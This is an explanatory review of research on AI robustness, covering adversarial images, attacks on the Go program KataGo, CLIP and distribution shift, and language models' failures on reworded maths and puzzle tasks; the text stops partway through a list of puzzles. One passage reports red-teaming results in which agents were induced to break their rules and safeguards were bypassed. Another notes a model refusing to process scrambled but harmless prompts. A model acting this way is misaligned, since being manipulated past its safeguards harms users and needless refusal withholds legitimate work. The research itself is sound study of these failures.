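The main defense is adversarial training, in which engineers add altered images with their correct labels to the training data. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error rate on one type of altered digit from 89.4% to 17.9%. Researchers now measure progress by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after a standard set of attacks. The usual test uses CIFAR-10 images and allows each pixel value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255.

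The record on that test was about 71% in 2023. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 73.71%. The best model in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) reaches 75.28%, though that survey covers only models published up to 2024. The model's resistance comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images, of which it gets 93.6% right, about 6 points below the best ordinary network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four robust networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and the best scored 62.3% with changes of up to 4 steps.

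Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether scale would close the gap. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves rise slowly and level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

People would not score 100% either. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered images that their best network got wrong. Their average score on the full set would be about 90%, assuming that people would get all the other images right. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images the network missed to be invalid, because the alteration had blurred the object beyond recognition or produced a convincing picture of something else. Removing them raises the network's score to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%, which leaves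 a gap of 17 points. Three people are a small sample, and the alterations were designed to fool the network rather than people, so the true gap could be smaller.

These results support the skeptics' forecast more than their diagnosis. More computing power alone looks like a hopelessly expensive cure, but better training methods have helped, and nothing in the curves rules out a cheaper one. (Resistance to natural changes, such as snow or unusual lighting, is a separate matter with a different record.)

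### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

The board game Go makes a cleaner test, because the best programs play far better than any person and every legal position has a definite meaning under the rules. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a program meant solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary won 97% of its games by exploiting a flaw in KataGo rather than by playing well. KataGo misjudges the safety of its own stones when they form a large ring.

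*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) notes that people can easily teach a novice to counter the strategy, and tests three ways of teaching KataGo to counter it.

KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training games, and the program stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using 8% of the computing power used for the defense, and its win rate rose from zero to 92%. Next, they trained KataGo over nine rounds, and in each round it learned to beat a new adversary. Another adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's training compute, still won 81% of its games. Finally, in case the original network design was at fault, they built a program on a different type of network, the vision transformer, but ring strategies also beat it.

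Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the problem. KataGo learns by playing copies of itself, which rarely create such positions and would misjudge them in the same way. That would explain the original weakness without any appeal to understanding, but it explains less well why the weakness survived training on so many examples. The successful strategies differed in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, but what KataGo learned from one variant did not carry over reliably to the next.

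### Manipulating language models

KataGo resists adversaries better when it examines more possible moves, although one adversary still won 56% of its games when KataGo searched about a thousand times more than it needs for superhuman play. In January 2025 OpenAI reported that attempts to manipulate its language models o1-preview and o1-mini also succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer. In many cases the success rate fell toward zero, with some important exceptions.

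The results were less encouraging in a wider comparison that year, a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. People made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The organizers found little relation between a model's resistance and its size, general ability or reasoning time. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But its experts needed only 10 minutes for one model and more than 7 hours for another released six months later.

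These failures are poor evidence about whether a model understands. A manipulated model has often interpreted the request correctly and complied when it should have refused, just as people who fall for a confidence trick usually understand what they are told.

### Does vulnerability track a lack of understanding?

If a lack of understanding caused adversarial failures, training that reduces the failures should also make networks sort pictures more like people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with 1,008 computer-generated images, each designed to make two robust networks disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks used to make the images matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is roughly chance, but two networks that always disagree must average exactly 50% between them. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that had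 no role in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks can evidently become much more resistant to small changes without coming to sort pictures as people do.

The way researchers find these failures also limits what the failures prove. An adversary searches through a huge number of inputs and keeps the ones that cause failures. Even a system that understood its subject well would probably fail somewhere in such a search, so how hard the failures are to find is more informative than whether they exist. They are very easy to find in undefended image networks, where an imperceptible change is enough, whereas nobody has found a comparable change that makes an unhurried person mistake a panda for a gibbon.

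The Go result is the skeptics' best evidence. If understanding is the ability to apply an explanation to similar cases, amateurs understand ring-shaped groups and KataGo did not, even after extensive practice. But KataGo judges most other unfamiliar positions better than any professional. Its weakness shows that it lacks one concept, but we can infer very little from this about how well it understands the rest of the game.

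## Has robustness to changed conditions improved with scale and broader training data?

Adversarial attacks alter a picture to exploit a network's weak points. Until about 2020, networks also did badly when pictures changed for ordinary reasons, such as snow, a new camera or an artist's drawing style. They have since improved a great deal on these ordinary changes, and researchers disagree about what the improvement means.

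### Cows on the beach

A network may label cows correctly in pastures but fail to recognize a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) attributes many such failures to shortcuts. If most training photographs of cows also show grass, a network can label them nearly as well by detecting grass as by detecting cows. The usual test, on photographs held back from training, doesn't expose the shortcut because the cows in those photographs mostly stand on grass too.

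"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" illustrates the problem with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network correctly sorted new pictures that followed this pattern, but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned to use location instead of shape, and nothing in the training pictures ruled this out, since location predicted the label perfectly. People would go by shape because they already expect shape to matter. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it shares its weights across the picture.

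Whether a network takes a shortcut depends on its design as well as its data. Animals also take shortcuts. In one experiment, rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colors of its walls were smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues doubted that more data alone would solve the problem, and wrote that opportunities for shortcuts were "by no means disappearing" as datasets grew.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

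The standard test in those years was ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether networks would keep their scores on new photographs of the same kind. They collected 10,000 photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied much of the original set, choosing ones uploaded in a similar period. Like ImageNet's creators, they hired online workers to pick out the pictures that showed each class.

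Networks typically lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss that Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress.

An obvious suspicion was that researchers had tuned their networks to the old test for so long that the scores no longer meant much. In that case, later networks should have gained less on the new test than on the old one. They gained slightly more. The scores lay close to a straight line:

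new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

The choice of photographs mattered much more. Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who agreed that each photograph showed its class. The average network lost 11.8 points on photographs chosen to match the original test's level of agreement, but gained 2.1 points on those with the highest agreement. Both sets contained only correctly labeled photographs.

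Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that faulty matching had made the new test harder than intended, because estimates of agreement based on only about ten workers per photograph were noisy. They calculated that only about 3.6 points of the drop remained after correcting for this. But people score about the same on the two tests, so the extra difficulty hardly affected people and mainly affected networks.

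### Measuring robustness separately from skill

A better network usually does better on every test, so a high score on unusual pictures may reflect general skill and not any special robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two with a quantity they called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the standard test).

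Here β is the accuracy that ordinary networks with the same standard score reach on the shifted test. A network that follows the usual trend scores zero.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" compared 204 networks under 213 test conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as fog added to existing photographs, and others were natural, using unmodified pictures from a different source. Techniques that helped with the synthetic changes did little for the natural ones. Resistance to adversarial attacks, for example, had almost no correlation with effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test (−0.05).

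More varied training data was the only intervention that helped across several natural shifts, and it didn't help much. In the best case on the rebuilt test, it reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network, trained on 300 times as many images as usual, showed no benefit. Taori and colleagues concluded that progress would "likely require new algorithmic ideas". In 2020, these results were good evidence for the skeptics' forecast.

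### CLIP

The following year, OpenAI announced CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). In each round of training, CLIP predicted which of 32,768 pieces of text belonged to a given image. To sort dogs from cats, a user supplies the phrases "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the one that fits the picture better. Researchers can therefore test CLIP on ImageNet without training it on ImageNet's labels.

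The best CLIP model got 76.2% on the original ImageNet test, exactly the same as ResNet-101, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. Their scores on other tests were very different:

| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| Objects in odd positions and settings | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
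| Paintings, sculptures and other art | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |

The rebuilt ImageNet test shows how to calculate effective robustness. Recht's line predicts that an ordinary network with a standard score of 76.2% will get 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2, or about 64.4%. ResNet-101 got 64.3%, so its effective robustness is about −0.1 points. CLIP got 70.1%, so its effective robustness is about 5.7 points. (Taori and colleagues fit a slightly different curve, but it makes little difference here.)

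An even larger gap, 77.1% to 2.7%, appeared on ImageNet-A. This comparison is unfair because ImageNet-A was deliberately built from photographs that a close relative of ResNet-101 had mislabeled.

OpenAI's post announcing CLIP compares ordinary networks to a student who passes an exam by studying only the questions from past years. To test this idea, Radford and colleagues used ImageNet's labeled photographs, the equivalent of past exam questions, to train a new final step that turned CLIP's internal features into labels. CLIP's ImageNet score rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but its average on seven shifted tests fell slightly. It gained 5.8 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test and lost 2.8 on sketches. Much of what it learned from ImageNet evidently helped only with pictures like ImageNet's, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

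CLIP still had surprising gaps. It read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people, and OpenAI presented this as an example of poor generalization to images that CLIP's training data didn't cover. When counting the objects in a picture, it did barely better than guessing.

### Was it the captions, the size or the variety?

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the phrases used in testing, and the method of matching images with text.

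Learning from captions, which connect pictures with language, seems to explain little of CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs and this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. The two networks were equally fragile. They then trained a network on 15 million captioned Flickr photographs that do make CLIP-style networks more robust, but ignored nearly all of the text. This network got 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a network trained with full captions.

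Dataset size alone could not explain CLIP's advantage either. Taori and colleagues had already found that training on a random fraction of ImageNet lowers a network's accuracy but does not change its effective robustness. Adding more images of the same kind makes a network more accurate, but no more robust than its accuracy would predict.

The remaining explanation was the kind of images, and Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP was robust because its training data were more diverse. Their experiments show that the choice of images affects robustness, but not which property of the images is responsible. The later dispute is about that property.

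### People and machines on distorted pictures

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The alterations included blurring the pictures, adding noise, reducing them to silhouettes and giving them the textures of paintings. The participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as chair, dog and airplane.

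The best networks outscored people on most of the sets. More training data made the biggest difference. Fairly ordinary networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images did better than a more advanced design trained on one million. Adversarial training, by contrast, made networks worse at handling random distortions, and rotating the pictures by 90 degrees cut these networks' accuracy by 50%.

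People would probably have done better with more time to look at each picture. The researchers kept the viewing time short and followed each picture with a pattern of noise to make the brain rely mostly on a single pass through the visual system, since most of these networks also process an image in a single pass. The results therefore show only that networks can match people who see each picture briefly.

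The networks also made different mistakes from people. To measure this, Geirhos and colleagues counted how often a person and a network were both right or both wrong about the same picture, and corrected for chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The correction matters because accurate observers agree most of the time by default. If a person and a network are each right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the pictures. Error consistency is 0 at that level of agreement and 1 when they make exactly the same errors. By this measure, networks resembled one another much more than they resembled people, even when their designs and training methods were quite different. In many cases, networks trained on more data made more human-like errors, but a substantial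 gap remained.

### Are the unusual pictures still unusual?

Researchers call a sketch out of distribution because ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs. But CLIP's training data came from the web, which is full of sketches, cartoons and paintings, so a sketch of a dog may be an ordinary input for CLIP. If so, its high score shows that OpenAI's training data covered the test, and is little evidence of how CLIP would handle a kind of picture missing from that data. Skeptics predicted failure on new kinds of input, so on this view CLIP's score is no evidence against them.

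In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested the simplest version of this objection, that CLIP had trained on near copies of the test pictures. OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so they used LAION, a public collection of captioned web images that contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches. Similarity clearly helped. A network trained on LAION correctly labeled about 69% of the sketches with near duplicates, but only 35% of those with no close counterpart.

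Next, they removed the 8.3 million images, out of about 200 million, that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet image did. A new CLIP model trained on the rest got 44.8% of the sketches right, compared with 50.2% for the model trained on the full set. An ordinary ImageNet network with the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test would get only about 14%. So the removed images accounted for about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage.

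But removing sketches that resemble the test sketches leaves many others in the data. A network that has seen drawings of cats and photographs of dogs may be able to infer what a drawing of a dog looks like. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore set out to remove drawings altogether (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labeled thousands of images by hand and used them to train a classifier that separates natural photographs from what they call renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. At least 7.9% of the 200 million images, about 16 million, were renditions. Even the 2023 paper's collection with the fewest test-like images was at least 6.4% renditions.

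"In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization" describes training CLIP on 57 million images that a classifier had confidently identified as natural. This model did significantly worse on renditions, such as drawings and paintings, than CLIP trained on the usual mixture of images. The paper concludes that web-scale training creates only an "illusion" of generalization to new kinds of pictures.

The word "illusion" fairly describes the belief that CLIP's scores proved it could handle kinds of pictures it had never seen. But it is misleading about CLIP's usefulness, since a network that learned to recognize sketches by training on them can still recognize sketches. In the 2023 study, CLIP kept most of its advantage after the closest matches were removed from its training data, presumably because it could apply what it had learned from other drawings. This is evidence against the idea that CLIP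 is a lookup table that needs a close match for every input.

### Current models and a medical case

Today's leading models accept both pictures and text, and their developers rarely disclose the training data. Outsiders therefore can't retrain a model with all the drawings removed, and they can seldom be sure that a given kind of picture is new to it, but they can distort pictures and measure how much its answers worsen. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) did this for a range of vision-language models and found that robustness was "not a function of parameter count", the usual measure of a model's size. Larger models are therefore not necessarily more robust, which fits the finding of Fang and colleagues that the training data matter most.

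Specialized uses have received less attention. *RemoteShield* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about satellite images, notes that researchers have rarely tested them under realistic conditions, where the image may be degraded and the question oddly worded at the same time.

Broader training data may not be enough to make a network robust. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network, built before CLIP, that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token that staff placed in the picture, and used that to predict pneumonia, because some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others.

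Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 30% of the patients at the first and 2% at the second have pneumonia. A program that recognizes only the hospital could rate every X-ray from the first as more suspicious than every X-ray from the second. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, it would rank them correctly about 76% of the time, counting ties as half correct. At a new hospital, where every X-ray carries the same token, it would do no better than chance.

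More varied training data helps when it breaks the link between a shortcut and the right answer. Adding twenty more hospitals would not necessarily do that, because recognizing the hospital still improves the program's guesses as long as rates of pneumonia differ between hospitals. Web pictures probably worked better for the cow problem because they include cows on beaches, in cartoons and on milk cartons, which makes grass a poor guide. For the X-rays, engineers would have to hide the tokens or balance the numbers of sick and healthy patients from each hospital.

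### What this means for the skeptics' forecast

The evidence on natural changes supports the skeptics' claim that networks fail beyond their training data, but gives much less support to their claim that more data will not fix these failures. CLIP did worse on drawings when it was trained only on photographs, but adding drawings to the training data largely fixed the problem without a new theory of vision. Taori and colleagues' expectation that progress would need new algorithms was out of date within about a year. CLIP's training method was new, but Fang and colleagues found that the method did not make it robust.

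A skeptic can reply that nobody can collect examples of everything, and that rare events matter most in uses such as driving. That worry is reasonable, but it is a weaker forecast than the original one because it implies that failures will become rarer as training data broaden, though perhaps not rare enough.

The diagnosis that networks lack understanding is harder to assess. A network that must train on drawings to recognize them seems not to have grasped what makes a dog a dog. People seem to need little or no such training. In 1962 the psychologists Julian Hochberg and Virginia Brooks described a child who had seen almost no pictures before the age of 19 months, and who then correctly named objects in line drawings. However, they studied only one child.

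However, the child had spent those months walking around objects, picking them up and watching them move, which would teach anyone a lot about the outlines of objects. CLIP had only still images and captions. It might struggle with drawings because it lacks an understanding that no amount of data would supply, or because it never had that kind of experience, and we cannot determine which from tests on still pictures.

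## Do models fail when a familiar problem is reworded?

Researchers test language models much as they test vision systems, by changing something that should not matter and checking whether the answers get worse. In a math problem, they might change the names or numbers, or add an irrelevant sentence. A system that understands how the problem works should solve both versions about equally often. Skeptics expect a system that has only learned what such problems look like to do worse on the altered version.

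A lower score on the altered version can have several causes. The model may have memorized the original wording because its training data contained the test questions or close copies, a problem researchers call contamination. Skeptics suspect something close to this. But the altered version may also require a harder calculation, such as adding 318 and 275 instead of 31 and 8, or the change may mean the question can reasonably be read another way.

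A gap due to memorization should be larger for questions that were public before the model was trained. A gap due to arithmetic should shrink when the model can use a calculator or write a program. A gap due to ambiguity should shrink when researchers remove the ambiguous questions.

### The Alice problem

Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? He has Alice's six sisters plus Alice herself, so the answer is seven. In general, if Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, each brother has *M* + 1 sisters, whatever *N* is.

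Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, gave language models four versions of this problem, which differed in the numbers and in whether the brothers or the sisters were mentioned first. GPT-4o averaged 59% correct, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%, while most other models scored below 40%.

The averages don't show how widely accuracy varied between versions of the same problem. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Chance cannot explain this difference, because GPT-4 answered each version 60 times. If its true success rate were 50% on both, its score on each would typically differ from 50% by only about 6.5 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60)).

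As controls, Nezhurina and colleagues asked easier questions about the same description of the family. One was how many girls there were in total, which is also *M* + 1. Models that had nearly always failed the original problem did well on the controls, and the swings mostly disappeared. So the models could read the numbers, follow the family relationships and do the addition, but they combined these steps unreliably when the question was from the brother's point of view.

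Ambiguity probably doesn't explain the swings in accuracy either, because they remained in a version that replaces the siblings with male and female friends and states that all of them are friends with one another and have no other friends. This makes the Alice problem some of the best evidence that the models of 2024 lacked a stable method for a simple task, although four to six versions of each problem is a small sample.

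Nezhurina and colleagues also looked for contamination. They released the original problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June, solved it nearly every time but did badly on an unpublished version that mentions both Alice and her brother Bob. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem, and it showed the same pattern. This shows that contamination could explain Sonnet's results, but not that it does. A few weeks was not much time for the problem to get into Sonnet's training data, and the version with Bob may be harder.

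Reasoning models did better, but many were still erratic. On the friends version, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59% and o1-mini 53%. A smaller model trained on R1's outputs scored 94% on a standard set of competition problems but 0.3% on the friends version. Scores for OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly, and both models averaged more than 70% on the friends version and two harder ones. The first version of the study, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), reported a breakdown in "all" leading models, and the published version changed this to "most". The newest closed model tested dates from January 2025, and there appears to be no retest on models from 2026.

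### New numbers in school mathematics

Much of the debate about rewording concerns GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI commissioned more than a thousand new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, and kept them private. Some families of models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both sets. Models that assigned GSM8K's exact wording a higher probability tended to have larger gaps between their two scores, which suggests memorization.

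Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025), most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates for *GSM-Symbolic*, first released in October 2024. They filled in new names and numbers to make 50 variants of each problem, then tested 25 models on the variants. Scores varied from one set of variants to the next, and most models did worse on the variants than on the originals. The researchers suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead replicate reasoning steps from their training data.

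*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post written in November 2024, argues that the variation is about what one should expect. Suppose a model solves each problem with probability *p*. On a set of 100 problems, the standard deviation of its score is

√(100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)).

For Llama 3 8B, which solved 74% of the originals, this comes to 4.4 points, so about 95% of its scores should fall between 65% and 83%. Its actual scores ranged from about 69% to 81%.

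The post also notes that the variants could be harder than the original problems. One original problem involves 62 toys, but its template uses totals between 100 and 500. The post estimates that the larger numbers alone would lower the small model Phi-3.5-mini's score on this problem by 4.5 points, close to its overall drop of 5.9 points. They would lower Llama 3 8B's score by less than one point.

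Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models, all small enough for them to run themselves. Using a statistical analysis that allowed for some templates being harder than others, they found a significant change in only 8 of the 20. They confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers, and correcting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. One model's drop disappeared when it wrote a program instead of doing the sums itself, which suggests that its trouble was arithmetic. Only two models showed a change for which they found no explanation other than learned patterns.

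A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, especially with only 100 original problems for comparison. But the result is too weak to support a general claim that language models cannot reason.

### An irrelevant sentence

The best-known result in *GSM-Symbolic* comes from adding an irrelevant detail to a problem. In one example, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding such details lowered scores by as much as 65%, and GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

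*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a retest from March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its altered questions, so the testers had Claude write new ones, and scores dropped by similar amounts. The testers then used GPT-5.5 to remove questions where the added sentence was not truly irrelevant, which left only 117 of 945. In one rejected question, officials had later reclassified three of a basketball player's shots as two-pointers, which might well change his total. On the remaining questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is not distinguishable from zero.

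GPT-4o did about as well as the newer models on the filtered questions. Its large drop on the unfiltered ones therefore seems to come at least partly from the questions, not just from an older model's weakness, which is good evidence for the ambiguity explanation.

However, an AI judge may reject the very sentences that confuse AI systems, and no people took the test. (A more lenient AI judge kept 36% of the questions, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.) Ambiguity also doesn't explain mistakes on the kiwi problem well, since small kiwis still count as kiwis. The post's answer is that people rarely mention a detail unless it matters, and that most numbers in a school exercise are meant to be used.

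Newer models also seem harder to distract. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same 100 problems. It found that irrelevant context caused GPT-4o mini (2024) to collapse, but not o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash (both 2025).

### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that because language models learn to predict text from the internet, they should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They should also do better on common tasks than on rare ones.

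One test uses a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, for example, "cat" becomes "png". GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, even though decoding takes the same steps in both cases.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely. The gap between common and rare tasks had nearly closed. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. But a gap reappeared on harder versions of the tasks, such as sorting words that all began with *i* into reverse alphabetical order.

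The cipher result is unusually informative because neither a harder calculation nor an ambiguous question can explain it. Simple memorization doesn't explain it either, since the model has probably never seen most of these messages in code. The researchers predicted the failure from the training method, without a general claim about understanding. The failure reflects a bias that a system could have alongside a real ability to decode, and o1-preview appears to have both.

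In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues kept familiar tasks but changed the rules, such as by asking models to add in base 9, where 15 + 36 is 52 instead of 51. GPT-4 usually did better than chance under the new rules but clearly worse than under the usual ones. The researchers also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood the new rules, which makes misreading a less likely cause. They concluded that the models had some general skill but often relied on procedures tied to the familiar version. Most people would also find base 9 harder, so a drop alone does not distinguish the models from people.

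There appears to be no retest of the cipher or of Wu's full set of tasks on models from 2025 or 2026.

### Unfamiliar alphabets

Letter-string puzzles ask, for example, what *ijkl* should become if *abcd* becomes *abce*. Most people say *ijkm*. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat students on many of these puzzles, and concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy. Critics suspected that it was relying on the familiar order of the alphabet. *Response* (2023) tested GPT-3 with a reordered alphabet, and the results cast doubt on the claim that it had learned to reason by analogy.

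Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared three GPT models with about 260 people on puzzles that used different alphabets. Some alphabets had between 2 and 20 letters out of place, and others consisted of symbols. Each question to a model included the alphabet in its new order. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became stranger. The difference between people and models was smaller on harder puzzles, where people did badly too.

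Lewis and Mitchell found an even clearer contrast with grids of numbers in which one entry is missing. When the gap was in its usual place, at the bottom right, GPT-4 scored 81% and people scored 72%. When the gap could be anywhere, GPT-4 scored 48% and people scored 77%. GPT-4 could still identify where the gap was, so it had not misread the format. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected either GPT-4 or people, so a familiar layout evidently mattered more to GPT-4 than familiar characters.

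In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to the alphabet results by arguing that the puzzles require a solver to work out each letter's position in a strange list, and that language models are bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run programs, it used them to find the positions and did about as well as people. It also succeeded with a second, newly made alphabet. Of its remaining errors, 46% followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

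This supports the view that a harder calculation caused much of the drop, but it isn't conclusive, because Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet. Perhaps the models could do each step but not reliably combine them, as with the Alice problem.

*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five recent models on Webb's puzzles. People had averaged 51.5% on the harder half, which uses steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-5.4 scored 97.3%, Kimi-K3 85.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 76.0%, Qwen3.8-27B 62.7% and GLM-5.3 29.5%. The puzzles use a single scrambled alphabet that has been online since 2023, so it may have been in the models' training data. Long and colleagues did not test the models on a new alphabet.

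### Old and new scores

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice problem | GPT-4o: 59% | No retest on 2026 models |
| Math problem with an irrelevant sentence | GPT-4o: 94.9% → 63.0% | Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5: loss of 0–2 points (filtered questions) |
| Cipher, likely → unlikely message | GPT-4: 51% → 13% | o1-preview: 92% → 47% |
| Letter puzzles, unfamiliar alphabets | GPT-4: 45% (people: 75%) | GPT-5.4: 97% (people: 51.5%) |

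Only the cipher row compares models on the same questions. The letter puzzles in the last row come from different sets, which is why the human scores differ so much.

Recent models still have trouble with some changes to the text itself. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rearranges the text of competition math problems in 13 ways. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about half for two smaller open models. Gemini scored 99% on one layout when the text ran horizontally and 65% when it ran vertically. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, but mostly because it refused to process the scrambled prompts, so we can't infer much about its reasoning from that drop.

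*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that typing errors also matter. Simulated keyboard slips lowered GPT-5.4's scores by an average of 14.7 points in its reasoning mode, a larger drop than in its standard mode. Scores fell most on grade-school math. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted the behavior of computer programs with 99% accuracy but became much less reliable when the researchers altered the tests.

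A model has to recover the question from a scrambled layout or typing errors before it can answer, and a typing error can destroy information, so these changes are not purely irrelevant. Failing on them is still a real weakness, since people who use these systems make typing errors. But it differs from the weakness that skeptics inferred in 2024, when a new number or an extra sentence seemed enough to defeat a leading model. Where researchers have repeated those tests, the best models now do much better, contrary to the skeptics' forecast. The models of 2026 vary widely, which suggests that this kind of reliability depends on how developers build and train a model, and that no one should assume an untested model has it.

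## Do reasoning models break down as problems get longer?

Giving a problem new names, numbers or sentences changes how it looks, but usually not how many steps the solution takes. Researchers have also made problems longer while keeping their rules the same. Skeptics expect long problems to reveal a lack of understanding, because someone who understands a method can use it on a large case as well as a small one.

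### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known test of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding or jumping them forward.
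- **River Crossing:** ferry actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
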